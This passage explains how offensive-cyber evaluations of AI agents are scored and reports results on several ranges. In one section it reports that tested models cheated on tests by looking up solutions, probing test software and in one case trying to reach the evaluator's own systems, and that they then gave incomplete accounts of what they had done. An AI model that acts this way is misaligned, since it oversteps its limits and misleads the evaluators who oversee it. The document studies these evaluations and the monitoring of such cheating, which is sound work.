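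Evaluators could compromise by routing an agent's internet traffic through a proxy, a server that can record or block it. *Agent in a Bottle* uses one to control and track its agents' online activity. For a cyber test, evaluators could allow documentation and software downloads but block sites where an agent could contact people or publish anything. The boundary is hard to draw because the same site may offer downloads and let users post. Restricting access also removes many published solutions, so a lower score could mean that the agent lacks a legitimate tool or that it can no longer cheat. To tell which, evaluators would have to run the same model on the same range with and without the restrictions and read the transcripts.

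## How a run is scored

A run can contain thousands of commands, which evaluators have to reduce to a few numbers. They might record whether the player reached the goal, how far it got, how much the attempt cost, or how many alarms it set off. Which player looks better often depends on which measure they choose.

### Flags, milestones and full completion

A flag is the easiest result to check because software only has to compare two strings. In Hack The Box's *Benchmarking LLMs for cybersecurity* (2026), a test of AI agents on web security challenges, the agent submits each flag through a tool that immediately reports whether it is correct. This leaves little room for dispute, but an agent that exploited the weakness gets the same mark as one that found the answer on a website. There is also no partial credit, so an agent whose attack failed at the last command scores zero, just like one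 that never found the login page.

Milestones distinguish between such failures by people as well as agents. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes an experiment in which 62 Meta employees, half of them not security experts, spent an hour on hacking challenges with a search engine, then an hour on different challenges with both a search engine and an AI model. The researchers recorded which phases of an attack each person completed, such as mapping the network or identifying a possible weakness, and how long each phase took. If the model helped participants get further without finishing, a score based only on finished attacks would not have shown this progress.

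However, averaging milestones can hide the most important result. Suppose a range has nine milestones, the last of which is taking over the network. One agent reaches the sixth in each of ten runs. Another completes all nine in three runs but gets stuck after the third in the other seven. The first agent has the higher average, 6 milestones to 4.8, but only the second ever takes over the network.

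Evaluators who count only full completions would rank the second agent higher, since it has three and the first agent has none. That makes sense if a single takeover would be a disaster. But the count doesn't show that the first agent may be one obstacle away from finishing, and that a slightly better version might get past it.

A player may reach the goal by an unplanned route that skips some of the milestones. Unless evaluators decide beforehand how to score such a run, a player that takes over the whole network may get credit for only, say, four of nine milestones.

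### Time and cost

Speed is hard to score because a player that fails has no finishing time. If one agent solves two easy puzzles in ten minutes each and gives up on eight hard ones, its average time is ten minutes. If another agent solves the easy puzzles just as fast and the hard ones in two hours each, its average is 98 minutes, so it looks much slower. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting the share of tasks each agent finishes within a fixed time, such as three hours.

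The median time describes a typical run better than the fastest time does. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports on a model that completed AISI's Zero Energy range in all 12 of its runs. Thesis9 gives the quickest run as 5 hours 18 minutes, at an estimated $50 in computing costs. An attacker who started 12 runs at once could use the quickest, but would have to pay for all 12, or about $600 if they all cost the same.

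A player's rank in a contest also depends on when it is measured. Alias Robotics' *Dragos OT CTF 2025* reports how the company's own agent, CAI, performed in an industrial security contest. CAI collected its first 10,000 points at a rate 37% higher than the average of the top five human teams, and it led the contest between the seventh and eighth hours. Its automated work stopped at hour 24, and it finished sixth, with 32 of the 34 challenges solved.

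Cost is also an imperfect measure because a developer can halve a model's price without changing what the model can do. The bill for a run leaves out the wages of the staff who built and repaired the scaffold. Token counts don't depend on price, but different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

### Noise, services and reports

An intruder who reaches the goal gets full marks for completion even after setting off every alarm. Irregular tests evasion separately, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on Irregular's network attack tasks but 52% on evasion. AISI's ranges in spring 2026 did not penalise alerts, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports. Their scores therefore could not distinguish intruders who triggered alerts from those who avoided them.

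Counting alerts is a crude way to measure how noisy an attacker was. One scan may cause 500 alerts about the same thing, while copying the password database may cause only one. The count also depends on which security tools the range has. Counting the milestones the attacker completed before the first alert that a competent defender would have acted on may be more useful, although somebody has to judge which alert that was.

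Defenders often lose points when a service stops working. The percentage of time a service was available is easy to calculate, but it doesn't show when the service failed. In a two-day exercise, 99% availability allows about 29 minutes of failure, which matters far more for an election website when the results are due than at three in the morning. Automatic checks can also be too simple. If a check tests only whether the page loads, the defender gets full marks even if the attacker has changed the results on it.

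Written reports are the hardest to score, so evaluators often leave them out. Hack The Box asks its agents for a final write-up to help show whether they understood the attack, but doesn't count it towards the score. A company that hires human testers pays mostly for the report, because its staff use it to fix the weaknesses.

Evaluators can check a report against what they know about the range. Suppose a network has four weaknesses, and an agent reports eight, of which three are real. The agent has found 75% of the weaknesses, but only 38% of its findings are correct, so staff acting on the report would spend much of their time on problems that don't exist. A judge who reads only the report may not notice the false findings, since a language model can describe them as fluently as real ones.

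### Weighting the steps

Counting milestones gives each one equal weight, but a skilled person may need two minutes to find a shared folder and a whole day to get from there to an administrator's account. A player that has completed half of the milestones may therefore have done very little of the work.

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* presents a system for rating the difficulty of a whole attack scenario. Test designers divide a test into steps before any AI system attempts it, and they rate each step on five capabilities: gathering intelligence, finding vulnerabilities, writing attacks that exploit them, deceiving people, and operational security, which mainly means staying hidden. Each rating normally runs from 0 to 10 and combines narrower ratings, for which Irregular provides guidelines. For example, the rating for how widely a player has to search is 0 if the player receives the exact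 address and service to attack, and 10 if the target actively hides almost everything.

A formula then combines the five ratings, c₁ to c₅, into a score for the step:

step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + e^c₃ + e^c₄ + e^c₅ − 4)

Here e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm, which reverses the exponentials. Subtracting 4 makes a step with five ratings of zero score zero. The highest rating largely determines the result. A step rated 3.0 for writing an attack and 1.9 for staying hidden scores 3.2, and a step with two ratings of 3.0 scores 3.7.

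The same formula combines the scores of n steps, s₁ to sₙ, and the designers add up to two points for the difficulty of planning the whole operation:

scenario score = planning ÷ 5 + ln(e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

Irregular's example is a ten-step exercise based on the methods of APT29, a hacking group that analysts widely attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Using stolen credentials to reach a second machine scores 3.4, the highest of any step. Collecting data on that machine scores 0.8, mostly because the attacker has to stay hidden. Planning is rated 4.2, which adds 0.84 points. The whole scenario scores 5.4, which is in the range Irregular considers suitable for an experienced security researcher.

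If every step counted equally, each of those two steps would be worth a tenth of the marks. The formula multiplies a step's weight by about 2.7 for every extra point, so reaching the second machine counts about 13 times as much as collecting the data.

Very different scenarios can still have the same total. Ten steps that each score 3.0 give 5.3 before planning is counted, and so does a single step of 5.3 with nine trivial ones. An agent that is reliable at routine work but can't do anything difficult might complete the first scenario and would probably fail the second. Irregular therefore reports the score of every step alongside the total.

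SOLVE+ estimates difficulty for people, but an LLM agent may find other things hard, such as using a graphical menu. The ratings are also partly subjective, although Irregular has a second person review them. Irregular describes the system as an early version. Checking whether players fail more often at steps with higher scores would test the weights. If the range has no defender and no penalty for alarms, the points for staying hidden reflect a difficulty that the player didn't face.

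### Three successes in ten runs

An LLM agent can make different choices each time it attempts the same task. Hack The Box therefore gives each model ten attempts at each of ten challenges, for a total of 1,000 attempts across ten models. Each attempt starts with a fresh copy of the target, and all models use the same scaffold, tools and instructions. An attempt fails if the agent has not submitted the flag after 100 turns.

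Even ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty. If an agent succeeds three times, its observed success rate is 30%, but its underlying rate could be quite different. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The Wilson interval is a version that works well for small numbers of attempts:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

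When AISI tested GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, it succeeded in three of ten attempts. With an observed rate p of 0.3, n = 10 and z = 1.96, the standard value for 95%, the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten, which gives an interval of 31% to 83%. The two intervals overlap so much that these runs alone are weak evidence that one model is better than the other. Even an agent that succeeds in all ten attempts could have an underlying rate as low as 72%, and one that fails in all ten could have a rate as high as 28%.

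An attacker may need only one success. If the underlying rate is 30%, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

or about 83%. The chance that all five succeed is only 0.2%, which would be the more relevant figure for a company that wanted the agent to do a job every day. The 83% is itself uncertain, because underlying rates of 11% and 60% would give about 43% and 99%. The calculation also assumes that one attempt doesn't affect the next. This is reasonable when every attempt starts with a fresh copy, but on a real network a failed attempt might prompt the defender to change the passwords.

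Evaluators with a limited budget may learn more from adding tasks than from repeating the same ones. An agent that always solves five of Hack The Box's ten challenges and never solves the others would score 50%, as would an agent that solves each challenge half the time. Another hundred attempts would confirm this difference but show little about how either agent would do on an eleventh challenge.

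Evaluators need some repetition to know how much results vary by chance. AISI averages five runs for each model on its CTF tasks. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models a single attempt at each of 23 CTF challenges under each set of instructions. They estimated that chance alone could change a model's result by about four challenges, so they warn against drawing conclusions from smaller differences.

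Evaluators also have to decide how to score runs that end early. The AI Security Institute reports that two models solved Zero Energy "in every completed run", which leaves out any run that did not finish. Excluding a run is fair if a server crashed for reasons unrelated to the agent. But if the agent caused the crash by deleting a file the server needed, excluding the run would make the agent look more reliable than it is.

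### How to calculate a time horizon

A success rate depends heavily on which tasks the evaluators chose, because any agent can get 90% on an easy enough set. The time horizon is meant to solve this problem by expressing difficulty as the time people need to complete a task. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), adapting it from item response theory, a method for analysing exams.

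The researchers first had skilled people attempt most of the tasks and calculated an average time for each one from the successful attempts. Then they ran each agent about eight times per task. Finally, they fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from almost certain success on very short tasks to almost certain failure on very long ones:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time t. Fitting the curve gives h and β. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve uses the logarithm of time because five extra minutes make a big difference to a five-minute task and almost none to a five-hour one.

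The formula becomes easier to use when rearranged as

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h ÷ t)

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 240 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. For a success rate of 80%, the left side is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task has to be 2.31 doublings shorter than 240 minutes. Since 2^2.31 is about 5, the 80% horizon is about 48 minutes. The same curve gives these predictions:

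| Time people need | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 95% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

The times measure the length of the tasks, not the agent's speed. An agent with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes or take all day.

Two agents with the same 50% horizon can also differ in reliability. With a slope of 1.2, the 80% horizon in the example would be 108 minutes instead of 48. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons on their software tasks were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. They had too little data to confidently measure horizons at very high success rates, such as 95%, that would matter to anyone who wanted to leave an agent unsupervised.

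An agent's measured horizon depends on whose time the evaluators use. When Kwa and colleagues compared people fixing problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The same agent would therefore seem to have a much longer horizon if it were compared with contractors. The average human time also excludes failed attempts, and only 286 of 558 attempts by people at the longer tasks succeeded. A task that half of the people who tried it failed to complete may therefore look shorter than it should.

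Peters (2025) applied the method to hacking tasks as a hobby project and estimated a 50% horizon of about six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. For the hardest set of challenges, Peters mostly used the time the first team took to solve each one in the original contest. Peters estimated the times for most of the other tasks with the help of an AI model. The fastest team in a contest is quicker than a typical expert, so using its time makes tasks look shorter and lowers the horizon. Peters accepts that this may partly explain why the horizon was only about a tenth of METR's for software.

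### Time horizons for cyber tasks

AISI uses an 80% success rate for its own cyber horizon and allows 2.5 million tokens per task. Its tasks are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. AISI timed experts on just over a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes.

AISI is more interested in the trend. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold per year. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing almost sixfold per year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not yet tell whether a faster trend had begun.

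The estimate of 4.7 months doesn't depend much on any one model, since leaving one out gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But all the models attempted the same tasks, so this check can't show whether the tasks are unusual. Only six of the tasks take people eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and AISI has few human times for these six. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. When a model hardly ever fails, there is little evidence of where its curve should start to fall, and the results would look much the same whether its horizon were 20 hours or 200.

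A separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research company, involved ten professional security experts. It found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. With two million tokens, the best models it tested had a 50% horizon of about three hours. The similar doubling times in the two studies make rapid growth more credible, but the horizons are not comparable because the studies used different tasks and success rates.

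*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus results, adds that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers repeated its failed tasks with ten million tokens. Some of this increase probably came from having a second attempt. Even if the extra tokens made no difference, an agent with a 50% chance on every task would solve half of its failed tasks on the second attempt, raising its success rate to 75%. Repeating the successful tasks as well would separate the two effects.

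### Points without the skill

A player can get credit on any of these measures for a skill it didn't use. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as using a shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or against its rules. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the test software for the answer.

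Every model in the analysis tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* counts five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. AISI concluded that the rate depends substantially on how developers train a model. In one case, a setup mistake had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. The attempt failed but set off a security alert.

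AISI found these attempts with a language model that read the full record of each run. AISI adjusted this monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples that people had identified, but it may still miss some cases, so the true rates could be higher. An agent's own report is poor evidence of how it got a flag. When asked, the tested models did not consistently disclose what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

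The figures count attempts, many of which may have gained the model nothing. AISI also has staff read transcripts before it publishes capability results. It says that, to its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in the results it has reported, but staff could have missed a shortcut they didn't recognise.

### How reading the transcripts changes a score

Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode measured how much difference such a review can make. A language model first read each transcript for signs of cheating. A simpler program then searched for suspicious words and commands, because the language model had overlooked some of them in transcripts of more than 100 messages. The language model reconsidered the cases where the two disagreed, and a person decided any that were still unresolved. Whether an action counted as cheating often depended on context. An agent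 could legitimately read a flag file on a target it had broken into, but searching for flag files on its own machine was cheating.

The researchers tested the models with three sets of instructions. The first did not mention cheating, the second told them to solve the challenge legitimately, and the third also listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

| Instructions | Challenges passed | Passed without cheating |
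|---|---|---|
| No mention of cheating | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Told to solve it legitimately | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Forbidden actions listed, with a penalty | 36.6% | 34.4% |

For the first row, the instructions didn't forbid the models from looking up a solution, and a person might reasonably have looked one up too. "Cheating" may therefore be too harsh a word, but a flag copied from a published solution still isn't evidence that a model can hack.

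Removing the suspect passes can also make a model look weaker than it is. With no rule against cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 challenges, 8 of them without a shortcut. When told to solve them legitimately, it passed 20, all without cheating. That is 12 more legitimate passes, far more than the four that chance might explain, so the model evidently could solve many of the challenges it had looked up. A review of the first run can't show whether the model would have passed those challenges without the shortcut.

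Evaluators have no obviously right way to count runs in which a model cheats. METR (2026) faced this problem when measuring the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR's usual rule is to count cheating as failure, which gave 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, well beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Leaving out the affected runs gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but removed all the data for several long tasks. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. To get a better one, evaluators would have to close the shortcuts and rerun the affected tasks.

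## How AI agents perform in cyber ranges

In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent had completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network for the first time. By November, two newer models were taking over a much better protected network in almost every attempt. Nobody was defending either network, and agents have done far worse in some ranges where another AI system was defending.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

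In AISI's first two ranges, the agent starts inside the network, as if somebody had already tricked an employee or stolen a password. It has to take over an entire simulated company in The Last Ones, and get through an office network to an industrial control system in Cooling Tower. Nobody responds to the attack, and both networks lack security tools that many real companies have.

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of its ten attempts in April and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Most of this gap comes from Mythos Preview's three complete runs. Those runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps, so its other seven attempts averaged about 18, only two more than Opus 4.6.

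Mythos Preview would probably have done better with more tokens, since it was still improving as it approached the limit. It did not complete Cooling Tower, where it got stuck in the office network.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. This version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, and was the first to complete both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. AISI points out that a model can become notably more capable without a new release. A range result therefore applies only to the version tested, and may be out of date even if the model's name hasn't changed.

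AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. AISI expected that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models, and began to build harder ones.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin. The network follows many standard defensive practices and has automated security controls. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no planted route for the attacker to find.

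AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and expected it to remain difficult for some time. It published these results on 1 December 2026:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an equipment fault. Counting that run as a failure instead of excluding it makes little difference. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate falls from 74% to 65%, compared with 76% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

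The newer Astra model and its predecessor both almost always succeeded, but the newer model took little more than a third of the time and cost about two-fifths as much. The newer model's fastest run, which was widely reported, took 5 hours 18 minutes, about a third of the median time.

GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, so OpenAI's models went from failing every attempt to solving the range almost every time within about four months. The AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. All three models come from OpenAI, so the results don't show whether OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic on this range. AISI expects to test other companies' models later.

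AISI also saw both Astra models form hypotheses about the network, test them, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before. For example, an agent might suspect that one machine accepts requests from another without checking them, send a harmless request to find out, and then write a small program that uses the connection. On a range with a planted route, an agent often needs only to recognise a familiar weakness and apply a known technique.

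### The conditions of the test

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. It used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI has since put tighter safeguards for higher-risk requests on the public release. A smaller group of approved security users gets a version with fewer refusals. Not every customer could therefore run such an attack at the median cost of $168.

No security team watched the network or responded. The automated controls could block some actions, but nobody investigated what triggered them. An agent could therefore make an easily detected mistake in the first hour and still have the rest of the day to recover.

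Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 points out that a small network has fewer ways in but also less to search. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look up an unfamiliar product or download a specialised tool, as a real attacker could. The restriction also makes the results more trustworthy, because searching online for solutions was one of the most common ways of cheating in AISI's other tests.

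The setup error gave the models access to more internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords or other credentials, but AISI says they effectively started with a foothold in the network. The test is therefore good evidence that the Astra models can move through such a network and take it over, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. The next version of Zero Energy will test the two starting points separately.

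The foothold alone did not make the range easy. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and still failed every time.

The starting point also matters for OpenAI's own risk rating. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capabilities as "Critical", its level for the most dangerous ones, if the model meets either of two criteria. The first is finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. The second is planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. AISI says its results support OpenAI's rating of the Astra models as Critical, particularly on the second criterion. Zero Energy fits most of that criterion, since the models had to devise their own attack on a hardened network. But the unintended foothold may have let them skip part of the start, and one network is a small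 sample of hardened targets.

### What the experts' search says about people

Experts looked for weaknesses in Zero Energy's design before the models did, using threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how) and a security review. The models still found a way to take over the network. The two groups had different tasks, so this result does not show that the models are better than the experts at finding attack routes.

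A reviewer reads a design and tries to remove as many weaknesses as possible, while an attacker works on the running network, can test each idea, and needs only one route. Some weaknesses also appear only when somebody builds the network, such as the setup error, which a reviewer could not have found in a correct design.

There is also a selection effect. Designers normally fix the serious weaknesses that experts find during a review, so the models can find only what the experts missed. Suppose a design has ten weaknesses. Experts find eight, the designers fix them, and a model later finds one of the remaining two. The model has found something the experts overlooked, but it might have missed all eight that they found.

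The review suggests that the remaining routes were not obvious, at least to specialists reading the design. It can't show how long skilled people would need to find one in the running network, or whether most of them would find one at all. AISI could learn that only by giving experienced testers the same starting access, tools and goal, and letting them attack for a comparable time.

The five months that AISI spent building the range cannot substitute for such a test. Thesis9 criticises news coverage that contrasted the model's five hours with five months of human work, because this compares the time needed to attack a network with the time needed to build it.

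### Single skills and whole attacks

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored much closer together on tests of separate skills than on Zero Energy, AISI's cyber range. In Irregular's short challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting weaknesses, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on both. On Zero Energy, one of the models never succeeded and the other succeeded in every completed run.

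Small differences can add up over a long attack. If an attack has 20 steps and the agent gets only one try at each, an agent with a 94% chance of success per step completes the attack 29% of the time:

0.94²⁰ ≈ 0.29

An agent with a 99% chance of success at each step completes a 20-step task 82% of the time, if a single failure ends the attempt. Real agents can usually try again, so this calculation exaggerates the effect of a single error. But some errors are hard to undo, such as locking an account or misreading a scan and spending hours on the wrong lead.

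According to the calculation, GPT-5.6 Sol should still have succeeded occasionally. It may have lacked an ability that Irregular's short challenges did not require, such as planning experiments when no familiar technique works.

Irregular and AISI report different results for GPT-6 Astra against hardened targets, but "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the targets may have differed a lot. Irregular found that the model could consistently exploit serious weaknesses in various targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The same model solved Zero Energy, which AISI calls hardened, in every completed run. A whole network gives an attacker many machines and connections to exploit, and a mistake in any of them may be enough, while a single well-maintained product may offer no such choice. The models in Zero Energy also started with access to internal systems.

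### Eight networks instead of one

A model might do well on one range because the network happens to suit it. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* reduces this risk by testing agents on 15 web applications and eight company networks of 156 machines. In the web tests, the agent looks for flaws in an application it can reach from outside. In the network tests, it gets an entry point and has to take over further machines.

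Liu and colleagues compared six AI systems, each a model combined with agent software, using the same prompts and number of steps for all six. GPT-5.5 with Codex, OpenAI's agent software, did best, solving 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks.

These percentages look low for a model that had completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, but the two results aren't directly comparable. AISI's figure is the share of runs in which the agent took over everything, while *AGENTCYBERRANGE* gives credit for each target. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* also limits the number of steps, and each of its networks includes services with no weakness to exploit.

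Liu and colleagues also gave the agents different amounts of information to find out where they had trouble:

| Level of help | Web applications | Company networks |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Address of the application | Address of the entry point |
| Middle | Also which pages have flaws | Also a map of the network |
| Highest | Also the type of each flaw | Also specific known flaws and hints |

With more concrete hints, GPT-5.5's success rate rose to 33.0% on the web tasks (from about 18 to 36 of the 110 flaws) and 46.3% on the network tasks. The agent could evidently exploit many flaws that it had failed to find or recognise by itself. But it still failed on two-thirds of the web flaws, so it also had problems other than finding them. A company may be considerably easier for an agent to attack if it has published detailed maps of its network or had one stolen.

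### Differences between runs

Liu and colleagues tested each agent in three independent runs and report that the same agent could solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. They therefore give both an average and the range from the worst run to the best.

Whether the average or the best run matters more depends on how someone would use the agent. Suppose three runs find 10, 20 and 30 of the 110 flaws. The average run finds 18% of them and the best finds 27%. An attacker who combined the results would have 60 flaws, or 55%, if every run found different ones, but only 30 if the best run found everything the others did. Evaluators who want to estimate the risk from repeated attacks should therefore report how many different flaws the runs found together, as well as how many each found.

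The same applies to defenders who use an agent to check their own applications. An agent that finds only a few flaws per run may be useful if later runs find different ones, although the defenders have to pay for every run and sort through the duplicates.

### Getting past a defence without hiding from it

The agents in *AGENTCYBERRANGE* often got past antivirus software by altering their programs, but they still triggered honeypots and left warnings in the logs. An agent can get past a security tool without staying unnoticed. If it tries ten versions of a program before one gets through, it may also produce nine alerts. A range that counts only captured machines would record this as a success, although an organisation whose staff investigate the first alert might stop the attack before the tenth attempt.

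Irregular's results suggest that agents have improved less at evading detection than at attacking. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on network attacks and on finding weaknesses, but scored almost the same for evasion (52% versus 51%). One company's comparison of two models can't establish a general trend, but it is a reason not to assume that an agent that solves Zero Energy could do so undetected.

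### Scenarios with several branches

An agent that follows a planted route may never have to choose between two reasonable plans. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* tests this kind of choice. Its designers study real incidents, extract the decisions the attackers faced, and arrange them in an attack tree, a diagram of the different ways to reach a goal and the conditions each step requires. They then build a new environment around the tree.

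For example, an agent might have a clerk's password and be trying to get the company's payroll data. It could log in to a file server, search for a more powerful account, or pretend to be the clerk and ask the help desk for access. If it tries the file server and the company blocks the account, a good agent notices and changes its plan, while a poor one may keep using the blocked password or continue as if the login had worked.

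CyScenarioBench has tests at three levels. Task-level tests cover a single skill, such as adapting a piece of code. Path-level tests require the agent to follow one branch through several steps. Campaign-level tests cover a complete attack with several possible routes, and the agent has to recover when something goes wrong. If an agent passes the task-level tests but fails the campaign-level tests, the problem is more likely to be planning or memory than a missing technical skill.

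When an agent fails, Irregular records why. The categories include choosing the wrong branch, pursuing a dead end, losing track of earlier information and failing to solve a technical problem. Evaluators could use these records to decide what to change in the agent's setup. For example, an agent that forgets passwords may need better notes, and one that keeps choosing hopeless branches may need a more capable model.

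The environments also simulate more human activity than most ranges. Simulated employees vary in caution and respond when the agent tries to deceive them. In some scenarios, the agent has to find a password in a recording of a meeting. A purely technical range would not test these skills. However, a language model playing an employee may be easier or harder to fool than a real employee.

Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train models on them, even by accident. But outsiders then can't check the trees, which matters because one of Irregular's measures is how far an agent departs from the best sequence of decisions. An agent that finds a better route than the designers did could appear to have made a mistake. Liu and colleagues published their tests, so others can inspect and repeat them, but future models may see them during training.

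Irregular acknowledges that the simulated environments are still artificial, that it measures accumulated errors only coarsely, and that it doesn't yet test groups of agents properly.

### Three tiers without a defender

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* tests what happens when an AI agent defends the network during the attack. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues first measured how well their attacking agent did without opposition, on three kinds of infrastructure:

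| Tier | Networks | Result without a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box PRO Labs | Two commercial practice networks | All 5 flags on one, in 77 minutes; 14 of 27 on the other |
| MHBench | Eight scenarios on an open research platform | 67 of 164 flags (41%) |
| CYBER RANGES | Exercises for companies and armed forces | Control of the central account system in every scenario |

The agent did best on the tier meant to be the most realistic, but this doesn't mean that military networks are easier to attack than research ones, because the tiers differed in time limits and scoring. Each MHBench session lasted 60 minutes, while sessions on CYBER RANGES had no time limit. The agent solved all of the small and medium-sized MHBench scenarios, so it may have missed many of the remaining flags because it ran out of time on the large ones. MHBench counted flags hidden in particular places, whereas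 on CYBER RANGES the researchers counted the machines that the agent fully controlled.

The researchers could not install their own defenders on the PRO Labs, so they used only the other two tiers to compare attacks with and without defenders.

### What the defending agents did

The defender had three kinds of work. It hardened machines by closing weaknesses, monitored them for intruders, and responded when it found one, for example by removing malicious software. On MHBench, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried three ways of placing it:

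- One defender on a single machine that lies on an important route through the network. This is cheap, but an attacker who finds another route may avoid it.
- A separate defender on every machine. The defenders don't coordinate, and a network of 30 machines needs 30 of them.
- One defender on the computer that manages the network, with full control of every machine. It can run the same security script everywhere at once.

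With the most effective defensive arrangement, the share of flags the attacker captured fell from 100% to zero on networks of both 6 and 30 machines. In the military scenario on CYBER RANGES, the number of captured machines fell from 16 to none. The defence was only partly successful in a scenario based on a company, where the attacker progressed at a third of its previous speed and captured 45% fewer machines.

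Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarise the results as attacker success of between 0 and 55%. The upper figure is a share of what the attacker took with no defender present. In the company scenario that was 11 of 13 machines, so a fall of 45% leaves about 6, or 46% of all the machines. The range comes from a few scenarios and particular defenders, so it doesn't predict how often an attack on another defended network would succeed.

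A time limit can also make a delay look like complete prevention. If an attacker normally takes its first flag after 25 minutes and a defender makes it three times slower, it would need 75 minutes and score zero in a 60-minute session. That delay might be enough for a company whose staff arrive within an hour, but an attacker with a whole weekend would still get the flag. Evaluators could distinguish delay from prevention by continuing some sessions after the official limit.

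The comparison also combines two effects, because the defender both prepares the network and responds to the intruder. If the defender closes the only usable weakness before the attacker arrives, the attack fails even if nobody is still watching. A third condition, in which a defender hardens the network and then leaves, could separate the effects. Zero Energy was roughly this kind of range, and the Astra models solved it, so it is especially important to know how much protection comes from the response.

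### A weak attacker can be a useful defender

The researchers also tested alias2-mini, a smaller model that organisations can run on their own computers. It captured no flags when attacking on MHBench, but when defending there it protected as many flags as Claude Opus 4.6 in the two arrangements tested with both models. Its initial hardening took 3 to 5 minutes, compared with 4 to 15 for Opus.

The defender's task was probably easier. An attacker has to discover how a network works and carry out a series of connected steps, while a defender with full access can improve security considerably by applying standard measures. A model that fails as an attacker could therefore still succeed as a defender, and its failure is poor evidence to the contrary.

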